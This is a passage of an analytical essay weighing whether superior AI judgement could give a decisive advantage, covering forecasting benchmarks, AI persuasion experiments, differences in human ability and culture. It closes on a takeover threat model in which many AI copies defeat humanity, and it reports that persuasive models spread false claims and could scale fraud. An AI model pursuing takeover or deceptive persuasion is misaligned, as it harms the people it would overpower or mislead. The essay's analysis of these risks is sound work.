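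Halving the initial error extends a forecast by roughly the time errors take to double, which depends on the system. Errors in the predicted orbits of the inner planets take millions of years to double, so astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead from imperfect measurements. In the atmosphere, errors double within days. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, estimated that cutting the initial error tenfold would extend useful forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days. A tenfold cut is about 3.3 halvings, so each halving adds at most about a day and a half.

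The formula has no ceiling, but weather forecasting seems to have one, which Hindustan Times puts at about 15 days. Errors in small features, such as individual storm clouds, grow much faster than errors in the position of a large weather system. As forecasters eliminate the large errors, the remaining ones double faster and faster, so each halving of the error extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added two days and each later one added 70% as much as the one before, the total gain could never exceed 6.7 days.

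Google DeepMind's hurricane model is an example of a large improvement under these conditions. In *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), AFP reported that the model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry reported that it had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts that season, by up to 30% at five days. Its predictions of storms' strength were only as good as the official ones.

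One extra day of forecast range is a small gain, but it may matter a great deal to a city in the storm's path. If an evacuation takes 60 hours, extending a reliable warning from 48 hours to 72 gives the city time to complete it. The same extra day is no use to an insurer who wants to know where hurricanes will strike next year. Barak and Edelman are right that better analysis adds little range in a chaotic system, but the value of that extra range depends on whether someone has a decision to make within it.

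Some distant outcomes are easy to predict even when the events leading up to them are not. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. An insurer earns a steady profit without knowing which houses will burn down. A long-term strategy that relies on averages like these needs far less foresight than one that depends on a particular sequence of moves.

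### How much room is left above the best humans?

Irreducible error is easiest to see in the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability q and a forecaster gives it a probability p, the expected score is

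q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Better judgement can shrink the second term but not the first. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21. Somebody who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, which better judgement could improve by only 0.01.

An improvement of 0.01 can be worth a lot of money. If a prediction market charges 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens, and the true chance is 70%, the contract is worth 70 cents on average and a buyer's expected profit is 17%. The AI bettors on Kalshi showed how quickly such profits can compound. So even if people are close to the limit of accuracy, slightly better forecasts may have large effects.

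How much uncertainty is irreducible also depends on what the forecaster knows. A newspaper reader may give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election, while someone with good private polling gives the same candidate 80%. An AI that reads more sources can reduce some of the uncertainty that a person would treat as luck.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that these tasks involve irreducible error, and they think human performance is already near the limit this sets. They consider chess different because it rewards fast calculation, one of the few respects in which people are severely limited. They compare AI with trained people, especially teams, who may use simple automated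 tools. They admit that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated probabilities.

### ForecastBench and its two-year-old humans

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments). Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events.

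In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, has several language models research a question before another model combines their reasoning. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed gap, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

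A noisy test can easily miss a real difference, so these p-values don't prove that the systems are equally good. Noise is a particular problem here because the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions later. The Institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

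Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in the 2024 baseline worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better than individuals. The company has a commercial interest, but its complaint matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction because they specifically mention teams. *Not So Fast* also notes that some of the supposedly judgement-heavy questions were about whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo or whether July would be the warmest on record, which are poor tests of geopolitical insight.

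Many superforecasters had expected AI to beat them on this test, but they weren't impressed by the test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey in which the median superforecaster predicted in early 2026 that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028. Some warned that with new systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually beat it by luck. Luck could explain a single top score, but it doesn't explain why several developers' systems reached roughly the same level within months.

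### Did the machines just copy the market?

ForecastBench gives every forecaster, human or AI, the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a system could score quite well by repeating that price. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how well a forecaster would score by copying the market price. On ForecastBench's scale, where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50, a copier would score about 70.9. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 when they didn't see the price and 68.1 when they did, so the models that saw the price would have done better by copying it than by trying to improve on it.

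Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none clearly beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, scoring about six and five points above the copier. Taken alone, each result would be statistically significant (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus argues that considering them alone is reasonable because others had singled out both before the analysis began.

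So the best AI and the best humans probably both add a little information to the market price. The superforecasters also fail the strict test, so it gives no reason to think they are better than the leading AI systems. The test also doesn't show that nobody could forecast better than the price. About half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left even an excellent forecaster little to correct.

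Other evidence suggests that people can still find mistakes in market prices. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts made the day before the November election for 16 US Senate races. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won an undecided race in Alaska. The superforecasters' lead would be larger if the Democrat lost.

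The gap is less impressive than it looks, because about three-quarters of it comes from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters were more confident in the Democrats who won. Senate results tend to move together, so this is closer to one correct forecast of the national mood than to 16 separate successes. The comparison also didn't include an AI.

### Newer contests

An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5, 2026, and other AIs finished second and fifth. Humans had taken the top two places in the spring Cup. But the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and the Cup gives the most points to those whose forecasts stay closest to the truth for longest, so a system that checks the news constantly can gain an advantage over a person who checks once a week, even if its judgement is no better.

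Speed seems to be a large part of AI's advantage in forecasting. In Telling the Future (2026), a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen recalls doubting a year earlier that language models could compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, though he compares tournament results to exhibition matches. Preseen's agent can do in half an hour what would take him a week. It read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. He suggests that people often rely on judgement because they don't have time for a full analysis.

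A separate competition between a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems is closer to the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Wilson (2026) analysed the spring round in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. In that round, the ten professionals could see one another's forecasts and discuss them. They had three days for each question, while the AI systems had 90 minutes.

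The score for each question is 100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability), where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's average score | Extra probability the professionals gave to the actual outcome, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | about 22% |
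| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | about 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about 0.3% |

Wilson's newest results, published on December 1, show that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places in a combined ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten, so adding more forecasters didn't help when most of them were weaker.

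There is now good evidence that AI forecasts about as well as a good human team on questions that resolve within a few months, but no test shows it reliably doing better. The results so far are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027. If the scores instead stay near zero for several more seasons while the underlying models keep improving, that will be much better evidence that people were already near a limit.

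AI forecasts that are only as accurate as human ones can still change a lot, because they cost far less. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A company that could once afford expert forecasts only for its biggest decisions can now get forecasts for hundreds of small ones.

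### Is there a ceiling?

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves coauthored on forecasts about film revenues and sports. In the study, prediction markets did only 3% to 6% better than simple statistical models. Reeves takes this as a sign that simple models may already capture most of what anyone can know.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans. He argues that sports are unusually hard to predict because leagues deliberately match teams of similar strength, since nobody would watch a contest whose result was obvious. The gain from using a market instead of a statistical model was also not trivial, at about half the gain from knowing the two teams' records. On Metaculus, where many questions concern politics, skilled forecasters beat a constant guess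 of 50% by about 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 in the sports data.

Alexander then estimates where progress might stop, using a rough scale on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. A score of 100 would require a world without chance. Two of his comparisons with earlier advances in forecasting suggest that AI might level off at 56 or 65. These numbers are little more than educated guesses, but they show how AI could hit a ceiling that is still well above the best humans.

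Differences among human forecasters also suggest that world affairs are less chaotic than the weather. According to Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as well as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. If political uncertainty grew the way errors in weather forecasts do, no plausible difference in skill could extend their range by 240 days.

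### Forecasts that a strategist would need

Barak and Edelman's argument is about strategies that unfold over years, but tests of AI forecasters rarely cover periods that long. The Metaculus Cup, for example, covers four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he believes human judgement still has an advantage over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this properly.

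A strategist also needs to know what would happen under each of several plans. In a November 2026 post, Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found it did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasting questions. Experts at the Institute expect gradual improvement and still consider superforecasters better than AI.

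Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose a party tends to win elections during recessions. A forecaster could correctly say that the economy will probably be weak if the party wins, even though its victory would not weaken the economy. A strategist who mistook this correlation for causation would choose the wrong plan. Researchers at the Institute are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test whether AI can tell correlation from causation. Unlike real events, a saved game can be reloaded, so they can change one decision and observe how the results differ.

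Forecasters' success has not extended to AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September. One miss at 5% is weak evidence, but Alexander notes that forecasters have underestimated AI every year. An AI planning around its own successors might make the same mistake.

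### Changing minds and changing behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction, about persuasion, is harder to test because it concerns what people do, and most experiments measure what they say. They criticise a study that asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, or whether they would give up a £20 bonus to charity. People lose nothing by believing a claim, and many donate to charity without being manipulated. Neither result shows that an AI could persuade somebody to do something dangerous.

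AI can clearly change opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Making models larger helped much less, as ten times the computing power added only about 1.6 percentage points to the average change in opinion. The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

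Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, tested models that argued for candidates in real elections. In the United States, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about ten points. A shift of that size could matter in a close election, but the researchers measured preferences and stated intentions, not how people actually voted.

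*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's question. Participants earned money for correct quiz answers while a persuader argued for a particular answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who earned a bonus for succeeding. When persuaders argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points with Claude and about eight with a human.

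The quiz takers lost money by following bad advice, which is evidence against the prediction. It isn't conclusive, because the stakes were low and the human persuaders were ordinary participants rather than trained salespeople or con artists. The quiz takers were also mistaken about what was in their interest. Convincing someone that a wrong answer is right resembles fraud, which people regularly fall for. Persuading someone to accept a loss they can see coming is much harder, as Barak and Edelman illustrate with the example of trying to talk a dog out of its bone.

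A fraudster can find more victims by contacting more people, however, without being unusually persuasive. Suppose one in 10,000 people who receive a message sends money. Ten million messages then produce 1,000 victims. Making the message 10% more persuasive adds 100 victims, while sending ten times as many messages adds 9,000. Even if AI never persuades better than a skilled human, it can hold millions of conversations at once and concentrate on the few people who respond.

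### Acting instead of predicting

An agent that can't predict an outcome may still be able to control it. A sailor doesn't need to forecast every gust between two ports, because she can adjust the sails when the wind changes. The exponential growth of errors makes long forecasts difficult, but it also makes quick corrections very valuable.

Suppose any deviation from a plan doubles every day, and an agent can correct its course to within one unit. If it makes a correction every day, it is never more than two units off. If it waits five days between corrections, the deviation can reach 32 units, compared with 16 if it waits four. Reacting one day sooner therefore halves the largest deviation, just as measuring twice as accurately would. This means that reacting slightly sooner greatly improves control, even though forecasting slightly further ahead requires a large gain in accuracy.

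Chaos can even make a system easier to control. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed in *Controlling Chaos* that small, well-timed adjustments can keep a chaotic system in a regular pattern. These adjustments work because small changes to a chaotic system can have large effects, but whoever makes them has to measure the system often and understand how it responds.

Agents can also remove uncertainty before it causes trouble. An airline that can't predict the price of fuel can sign a contract that fixes it. Other preparations are useful in almost any future. A company with plenty of cash and computing power can be in a better position than its rivals when a crisis arrives, even if it didn't know which crisis was coming. It can also take a short step, look at the result and choose again, without working out a ten-year plan.

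This reply weakens Barak and Edelman's argument without refuting it. They would probably answer that short-term AI is good at short steps with visible results, and that a human chief executive can use such AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that fast reactions matter in few real tasks, and that people can build narrow tools for those, as they have for nuclear reactors. Speed is likely to matter most in areas such as financial trading and computer security, where a problem can grow within minutes and an agent can act on it at once. It matters far less when results are slow to appear, as in a five-year drug trial, because even a very fast AI has to wait for them.

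## What do differences in ability among people and among species show?

Nobody has yet seen how a company or a country fares after ten years under an AI with better judgement than any person, so both sides of the debate look for evidence in existing differences in ability. Some people reason much better than others, and humans have far more power over the world than chimpanzees do.

### Narrow differences, wide outcomes

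Gwern argues that people differ very little in absolute terms. For example, reaction times vary only slightly, and people can repeat between three and seven digits backwards. Yet these small differences strongly influence who gets rich, who commits crimes and who does leading scientific research.

Whether the differences are small depends on the unit. Someone who can repeat seven digits backwards remembers more than twice as many as someone who can repeat three. IQ scores can't show whether the differences are small, because they only measure people relative to one another. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. About two-thirds of people therefore score between 85 and 115, however much they differ in ability.

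Brain size is perhaps better evidence for Gwern. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* points out that AI developers have to multiply a model's size to get a modest improvement. Human brains vary less than twofold in volume, but some people advance technology while others struggle with simple puzzles. One possible explanation is that many valuable tasks lie just beyond the average person's reach, so a slightly better brain can do a lot more of them. Another is that we exaggerate the differences, because tests leave out everything that nearly all people can do and everything that nobody can. A third is that some people have more harmful mutations, which add noise to the brain's signals. The first explanation supports Gwern, but the third would make people a poor guide to AI, since AI models don't differ through random genetic damage.

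Gwern also cites the psychologist Linda Gottfredson on how the effects of intelligence add up over a lifetime. Intelligence has little to do with how any one everyday decision turns out, but it tends to help each time, while good and bad luck cancel out. Suppose ability has a correlation of r with the result of each decision, and everything else is independent luck. Its correlation with a person's average result after n decisions is then

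r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r²)

If the correlation between ability and the result of a single decision is 0.05, ability accounts for only 0.25% of the variation in that result. But the correlation between ability and the average result rises to 0.45 after 100 decisions and 0.71 after 400. Real lives are less predictable than this, because a serious illness or a rich parent affects the results of many decisions at once. Like a player who wins 52% of games, the abler person becomes more likely to finish ahead as decisions accumulate, but not necessarily by much.

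### When traits multiply

A few scientists publish far more than the rest. Gwern suggests this is because scientific output depends on several traits multiplied together, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. The physicist William Shockley made a similar proposal in 1957. If eight factors multiply, someone who is 50% better than average at all of them produces almost 26 times as much as the average person (1.5^8), and someone who is 10% better produces about twice as much.

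The logarithm of a person's output is the sum of the logarithms of the eight factors that multiply to produce it. Sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve, so the logarithm of output does too, and output itself follows a lopsided curve called a log-normal distribution. Suppose each factor typically varies by about 20%, so that its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.2. The logarithm of output then has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √8, or 0.57. A person three standard deviations above the middle produces 5.5 times as much as a typical person, while somebody equally far below produces about a fifth as much.

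But someone who is 10% better at reasoning and average at everything else produces only 10% more. A wide spread of results therefore doesn't show that a small advantage in intelligence has large effects. In this model, small advantages have large effects only if they extend to nearly every trait. An AI might have such advantages, but few people do.

### Inside the top one percent

If extra ability stopped mattering beyond some level, differences among the most able people would have little effect on their careers. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, has followed people who did exceptionally well on a college entrance test by about age 13. The top 1% covers about a third of the whole range of ability (Wai, 2014), so even people within that group differ a lot.

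In 2005, Wai, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported that among nearly 2,000 participants from the top 1%, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to earn doctorates, patents and posts at leading universities. In a later study of 320 participants from the top 0.01%, 44% had doctorates, compared with about 2% of American adults. Another study followed 1,650 participants from the top 1% to about age 50. By then, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or very large companies, and the group had 681 patents.

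These figures are good evidence against a ceiling within the human range, at least in science. They are weaker evidence about how much ability itself contributed, because a high score at 13 could also get a child into special classes and, later, a better university. And more than nine in ten of the 1,650 had neither tenure at a major research university nor a top job at a very large company.

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* bases a bolder argument on Albert Einstein. In 1905, while working full-time at a patent office, he introduced special relativity, explained the jittery motion of particles in water and proposed that light comes in discrete packets. The paper argues that his brain can't have been very different from those of other leading physicists, so small differences near the top must produce enormous gains. But nobody measured how much better Einstein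 reasoned than his colleagues, so the paper only assumes the difference was small. One reader also objected that anyone slightly ahead of everybody else will find undiscovered physics first. A physicist who finds a theory two years before a rival gets credit for the whole theory, but advances physics by only two years.

### Why aren't chief executives geniuses?

Barak and Edelman use data on Swedish men to argue that the advantages of greater ability have limits. For decades, the Swedish military tested nearly all young men at about 18. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the results to the men's later jobs. Cognitive scores run from 1 to 9, and two points are about one standard deviation. Men who scored at least 5 also received a leadership score from a psychologist, based on traits such as social maturity and emotional stability.

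| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above the middle | Leadership score | Average annual earnings (kronor) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 676,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 6.8 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 802,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 640,000 |
| University economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 530,000 |

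Chief executives of large companies score below doctors on tests of cognitive ability. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that extra cognitive ability helps less in jobs that require long-term decisions. If processing information quickly were the key to leading companies or countries, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. They doubt that companies are simply overlooking cleverer candidates, given how much companies pay their chief executives.

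The test could not have shown a gap of three standard deviations, however. The top 4% of men all got a 9, so even a group drawn entirely from the top 0.1% would have averaged only two standard deviations above the middle. This cap on scores explains only part of the result, because an average of 6.7 means most of these executives scored well below 9.

A better reply is that companies choose executives for many traits at once. Suppose a board ranks candidates by the sum of k equally important and unrelated traits. A candidate whose total is z standard deviations above the mean will, on average, be only z/√k standard deviations above the mean on each trait. With nine traits, a one-in-a-thousand candidate (z = 3) is typically just one standard deviation above the mean in reasoning. So the Swedish scores are about what one would expect if companies chose exceptional people and reasoning was one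 of many traits they looked for.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, found some support for this in similar data on 1.3 million Swedish men. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, but in the top 5% for a weighted combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height. About 17% of these executives had the highest cognitive score, roughly four times the share among all men.

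The measured traits still leave most of the outcome unexplained. More than 100 times as many men in corporate management had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive but didn't become one during the seven-year study. Some may not have wanted the job. Knüpfer and his colleagues suggested to Science Norway that many of the cleverest people don't think the pay is worth the pressure and uncertainty.

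Adams and colleagues also looked at executives who moved between companies. The three traits predicted the companies' policies and performance even less well than the executives' own careers, which supports Barak and Edelman's view. But a modest average score doesn't by itself show that each further gain in reasoning is worth less than the one before, since selection on many traits would also produce one.

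### Does ability level off among top earners?

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) looked for diminishing returns more directly, using data on 59,000 Swedish men. Average cognitive ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige among professions such as accountant, doctor, judge and member of parliament were also unrelated to cognitive ability.

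Data from neighbouring countries contradict the plateau. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes a study by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö of more than 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway. In both countries, average ability rose most steeply with earnings among the highest earners. Terviö, who had analysed the Finnish data earlier in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), could not explain why the Swedish results differed. The Finnish records understate the very highest wages, but Terviö notes that this would tend to hide a steep rise at the top.

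The studies agree more than this suggests. Top earners in Finland and Norway scored about one standard deviation above median earners, so they weren't typically geniuses either. We would expect this even if ability had no diminishing returns. If ability and earnings both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.4, the top 1% of earners will average about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in ability, because many of them got there partly through luck or other strengths. Of these findings, only the disputed plateau would suggest a limit.

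A plateau would also be ambiguous, because it shows how able high earners are, whereas the debate is about what extra ability achieves. Terviö also grouped Finnish men by test score and found that average earnings rose with score across the whole range, somewhat faster near the top. Pay is a poor measure of what people achieve, as winner-take-all markets show, so he also cites research on patents by Aghion and colleagues. About 7% of the men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

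### Chollet's conversion ratio

François Chollet, whose 2017 essay argued that the bottleneck is people's surroundings, made another argument for limits in March 2026. The economist Noah Smith quotes his posts in an Asia Times essay. Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, the efficiency with which a mind turns experience into knowledge it can use in new situations, and says this ratio has an upper bound. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which changes very little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He accepts that people have not quite reached the bound and that machines will have faster processing and perfect memory, but thinks people can get most of these benefits from tools.

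How many fewer examples an AI could need than a person depends largely on how close people are to the minimum any learner needs, which nobody has measured. If the best possible learner needs 100 examples to master a skill and a person needs 125, an AI can cut the number by at most a fifth. If a person needs 10,000, an AI could learn from a hundredth as many.

Even a mind close to the bound might have a lot to gain. If a perfect reasoner would get 99.9% of the steps in a long task right and a person gets 99% right, the person's accuracy is within 1% of the optimum. But the person makes ten times as many errors, so the perfect reasoner's horizon is about ten times as long. Chollet could therefore be right that human intelligence is close to the bound and still be wrong that the remaining improvement would have little effect.

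Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, objects that any optimum depends on the problems a mind has to solve. People can think about only around seven things at once, which works well when a problem breaks into small parts. Someone can write 500 variables in a notebook but still can't see how they all interact. Towell's best example is the protein-folding program AlphaFold, which accounts for interactions among many parts of a molecule.

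Towell also relies on a theorem that no method is best at every possible problem. This is a weaker argument, because the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including ones with no pattern. Real problems share a lot of structure, so a single method could still be close to the best on most of them.

Smith accepts that people may be near the limit in some kinds of judgement. He writes that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when recommending a restaurant. Smith still expects AI to raise productivity greatly, partly because companies can run so many copies of it.

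### Why a country's score might matter more than a person's

Cognitive ability may affect groups more than individuals, as the economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015). Jones and W. Joel Schneider found that one extra IQ point predicts about 1% higher wages for an individual. Between countries, one extra point in the average score is associated with roughly 6% higher income per person. At those rates, a ten-point difference would correspond to about 10% higher wages for an individual but nearly 80% higher income per person for a country.

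Jones attributes the difference to benefits that people don't capture in their own wages. He argues that groups with higher scores save more, cooperate better and choose better economic policies. He says they can also manage production in which one mistake ruins the product, as in Kremer's O-ring model. On this account, a slight improvement in everyone's ability does far more than the same improvement in one person's.

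Averages predict outcomes better than individual scores do, partly because luck cancels out across millions of people. This explains why the correlation is stronger, but not why a one-point difference in average score goes with six times as large a difference in income as a one-point difference between individuals.

The direction of cause and effect is a more serious problem. Rich countries can afford better food, health care and schools, which raise test scores. Scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. Institutions also affect income. North and South Korea began with similar populations and now have very different incomes.

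Jones and Schneider's data on immigrants can support either reading. Among immigrants to the United States, one extra point in the home country's average IQ predicted about 1% higher wages, the same as for individuals anywhere. The other five percentage points therefore seem to come from the country people live in. The cause could be clever neighbours, as Jones believes, or courts, roads and schools that exist for reasons other than the population's ability.

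The scores are also disputed. Many come from a collection by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who used small or unrepresentative samples for some countries and estimated others from their neighbours' scores. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues later reviewed the African studies and found a considerably higher average than Lynn had. International school tests provide better data, and Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann found that these scores also predict economic growth. But better tests don't establish what causes what. The sixfold difference is best treated as an upper limit on how much more ability matters for groups, and the true figure could be much lower.

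### Larger brains or accumulated culture?

Comparing species covers a much wider range of minds than comparing people. Gwern lists a mouse at 71 million neurons, a cat at 760 million and a human at 86 billion. The cat has about 11 times as many neurons as the mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever. Gwern concludes that each added neuron probably brought less ability than the one before, and that humans took over the planet anyway. Extra neurons can therefore bring diminishing gains in ability and still lead to enormous effects on the world.

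The number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, since an elephant has about three times as many as a human. Most of the elephant's are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, so the comparison is imperfect. But early humans also had large brains for hundreds of thousands of years before they built a city.

Barak and Edelman put more weight on culture. They write that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more people's work, not necessarily because he was cleverer. They argue that individual intelligence hasn't been the bottleneck on human achievement since language developed.

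The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a fuller case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In one experiment he discusses, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning from others.

Henrich illustrates the value of learning from others with two imaginary groups. "Geniuses" have a one-in-ten chance of inventing something useful in their lifetime, and each has one friend to learn from. "Butterflies" have a one-in-1,000 chance and ten friends each. Anyone whose friend has the invention has a 50% chance of learning it from that friend. If p is the chance of inventing it alone, m is the number of friends and q is the share of people who eventually have it, then in the long run

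q = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q/2)^m

The last two rows of the table swap the groups' friends, which separates the effect of ability from the effect of sharing.

| Group | Chance of inventing it alone | Friends | Share who eventually have it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geniuses | 10% | 1 | 18% |
| Butterflies | 0.1% | 10 | 99.9% |
| Geniuses with more friends | 10% | 10 | 99.9% |
| Butterflies with fewer friends | 0.1% | 1 | 0.2% |

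With ten friends each, the less inventive Butterflies do as well in the end as the more inventive Geniuses. However, the model ignores how long a group waits for someone to make the invention, which still depends on ability even though sharing determines how widely the invention spreads. In a group of 1,000, Butterflies come up with it about once a generation and Geniuses about 100 times. If it were 1,000 times harder to find, Geniuses would wait about ten generations and Butterflies about 1,000.

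The two explanations also depend on each other. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn engineering, so culture requires a suitable brain. Henrich argues that culture and brains evolved together, because better tools and cooking made it worthwhile to have a brain that could learn about them. If he is right, human power came from a modest advantage that compounded over thousands of generations, but the advantage was more in learning from others than in solving problems alone.

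### What this implies for AI that can copy what it learns

If humans' advantage over other species came mostly from larger or better-organised brains, a moderately better AI design might produce another sudden jump in what a single system can do. If it came mostly from culture, another such jump seems less likely, because language models already learn from a large share of what people have written. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to add to what people can do together, without ruling over them.

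But AI systems can also share new ideas by copying, as a reader commenting on *Scaling laws vs individual differences* points out. In Henrich's model, this would be like having millions of friends and learning from them without fail. The culture explanation, which critics use to play down individual intelligence, is therefore a strong reason to expect large effects from many AI systems of ordinary ability.

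Copying still takes effort today. A language model doesn't permanently learn from each job it does, so its developers have to retrain it or give all the copies access to shared notes. Some knowledge also isn't written down anywhere. Smith gives the example of the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors are so precise that one the size of Germany would have no bump higher than a millimetre. Making them takes many small tricks known by different employees, and no single employee could explain them all. Smith thinks AI could learn such tricks from cameras and sensors in factories. That would spread them faster and also help lagging companies catch up with the leaders.

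Evidence from people covers only a narrow range of minds, all with similar brains and the same 24 hours in a day. No person can make 1,000 copies of themselves or fit ten years of thinking into a month. Even if extra ability gains a human chief executive very little, we can't infer from the Swedish data what would happen if one of those executives could run 1,000 companies at once or think for a year before every board meeting.

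## Could a modest lead overpower opponents who have similar tools?

An executive who could run 1,000 companies at once would have an enormous advantage today, but a much smaller one if every competitor could do the same. An AI or its owner would have a decisive advantage only if they could beat even rivals whose AI is nearly as good.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that hundreds of millions of AI copies could defeat humanity even if each were only as clever as a skilled professional. Many other accounts of AI takeover involve a machine so brilliant that it invents new weapons and outwits everyone who tries to stop it. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. We would have good reason to worry about them even if none of them was a genius.

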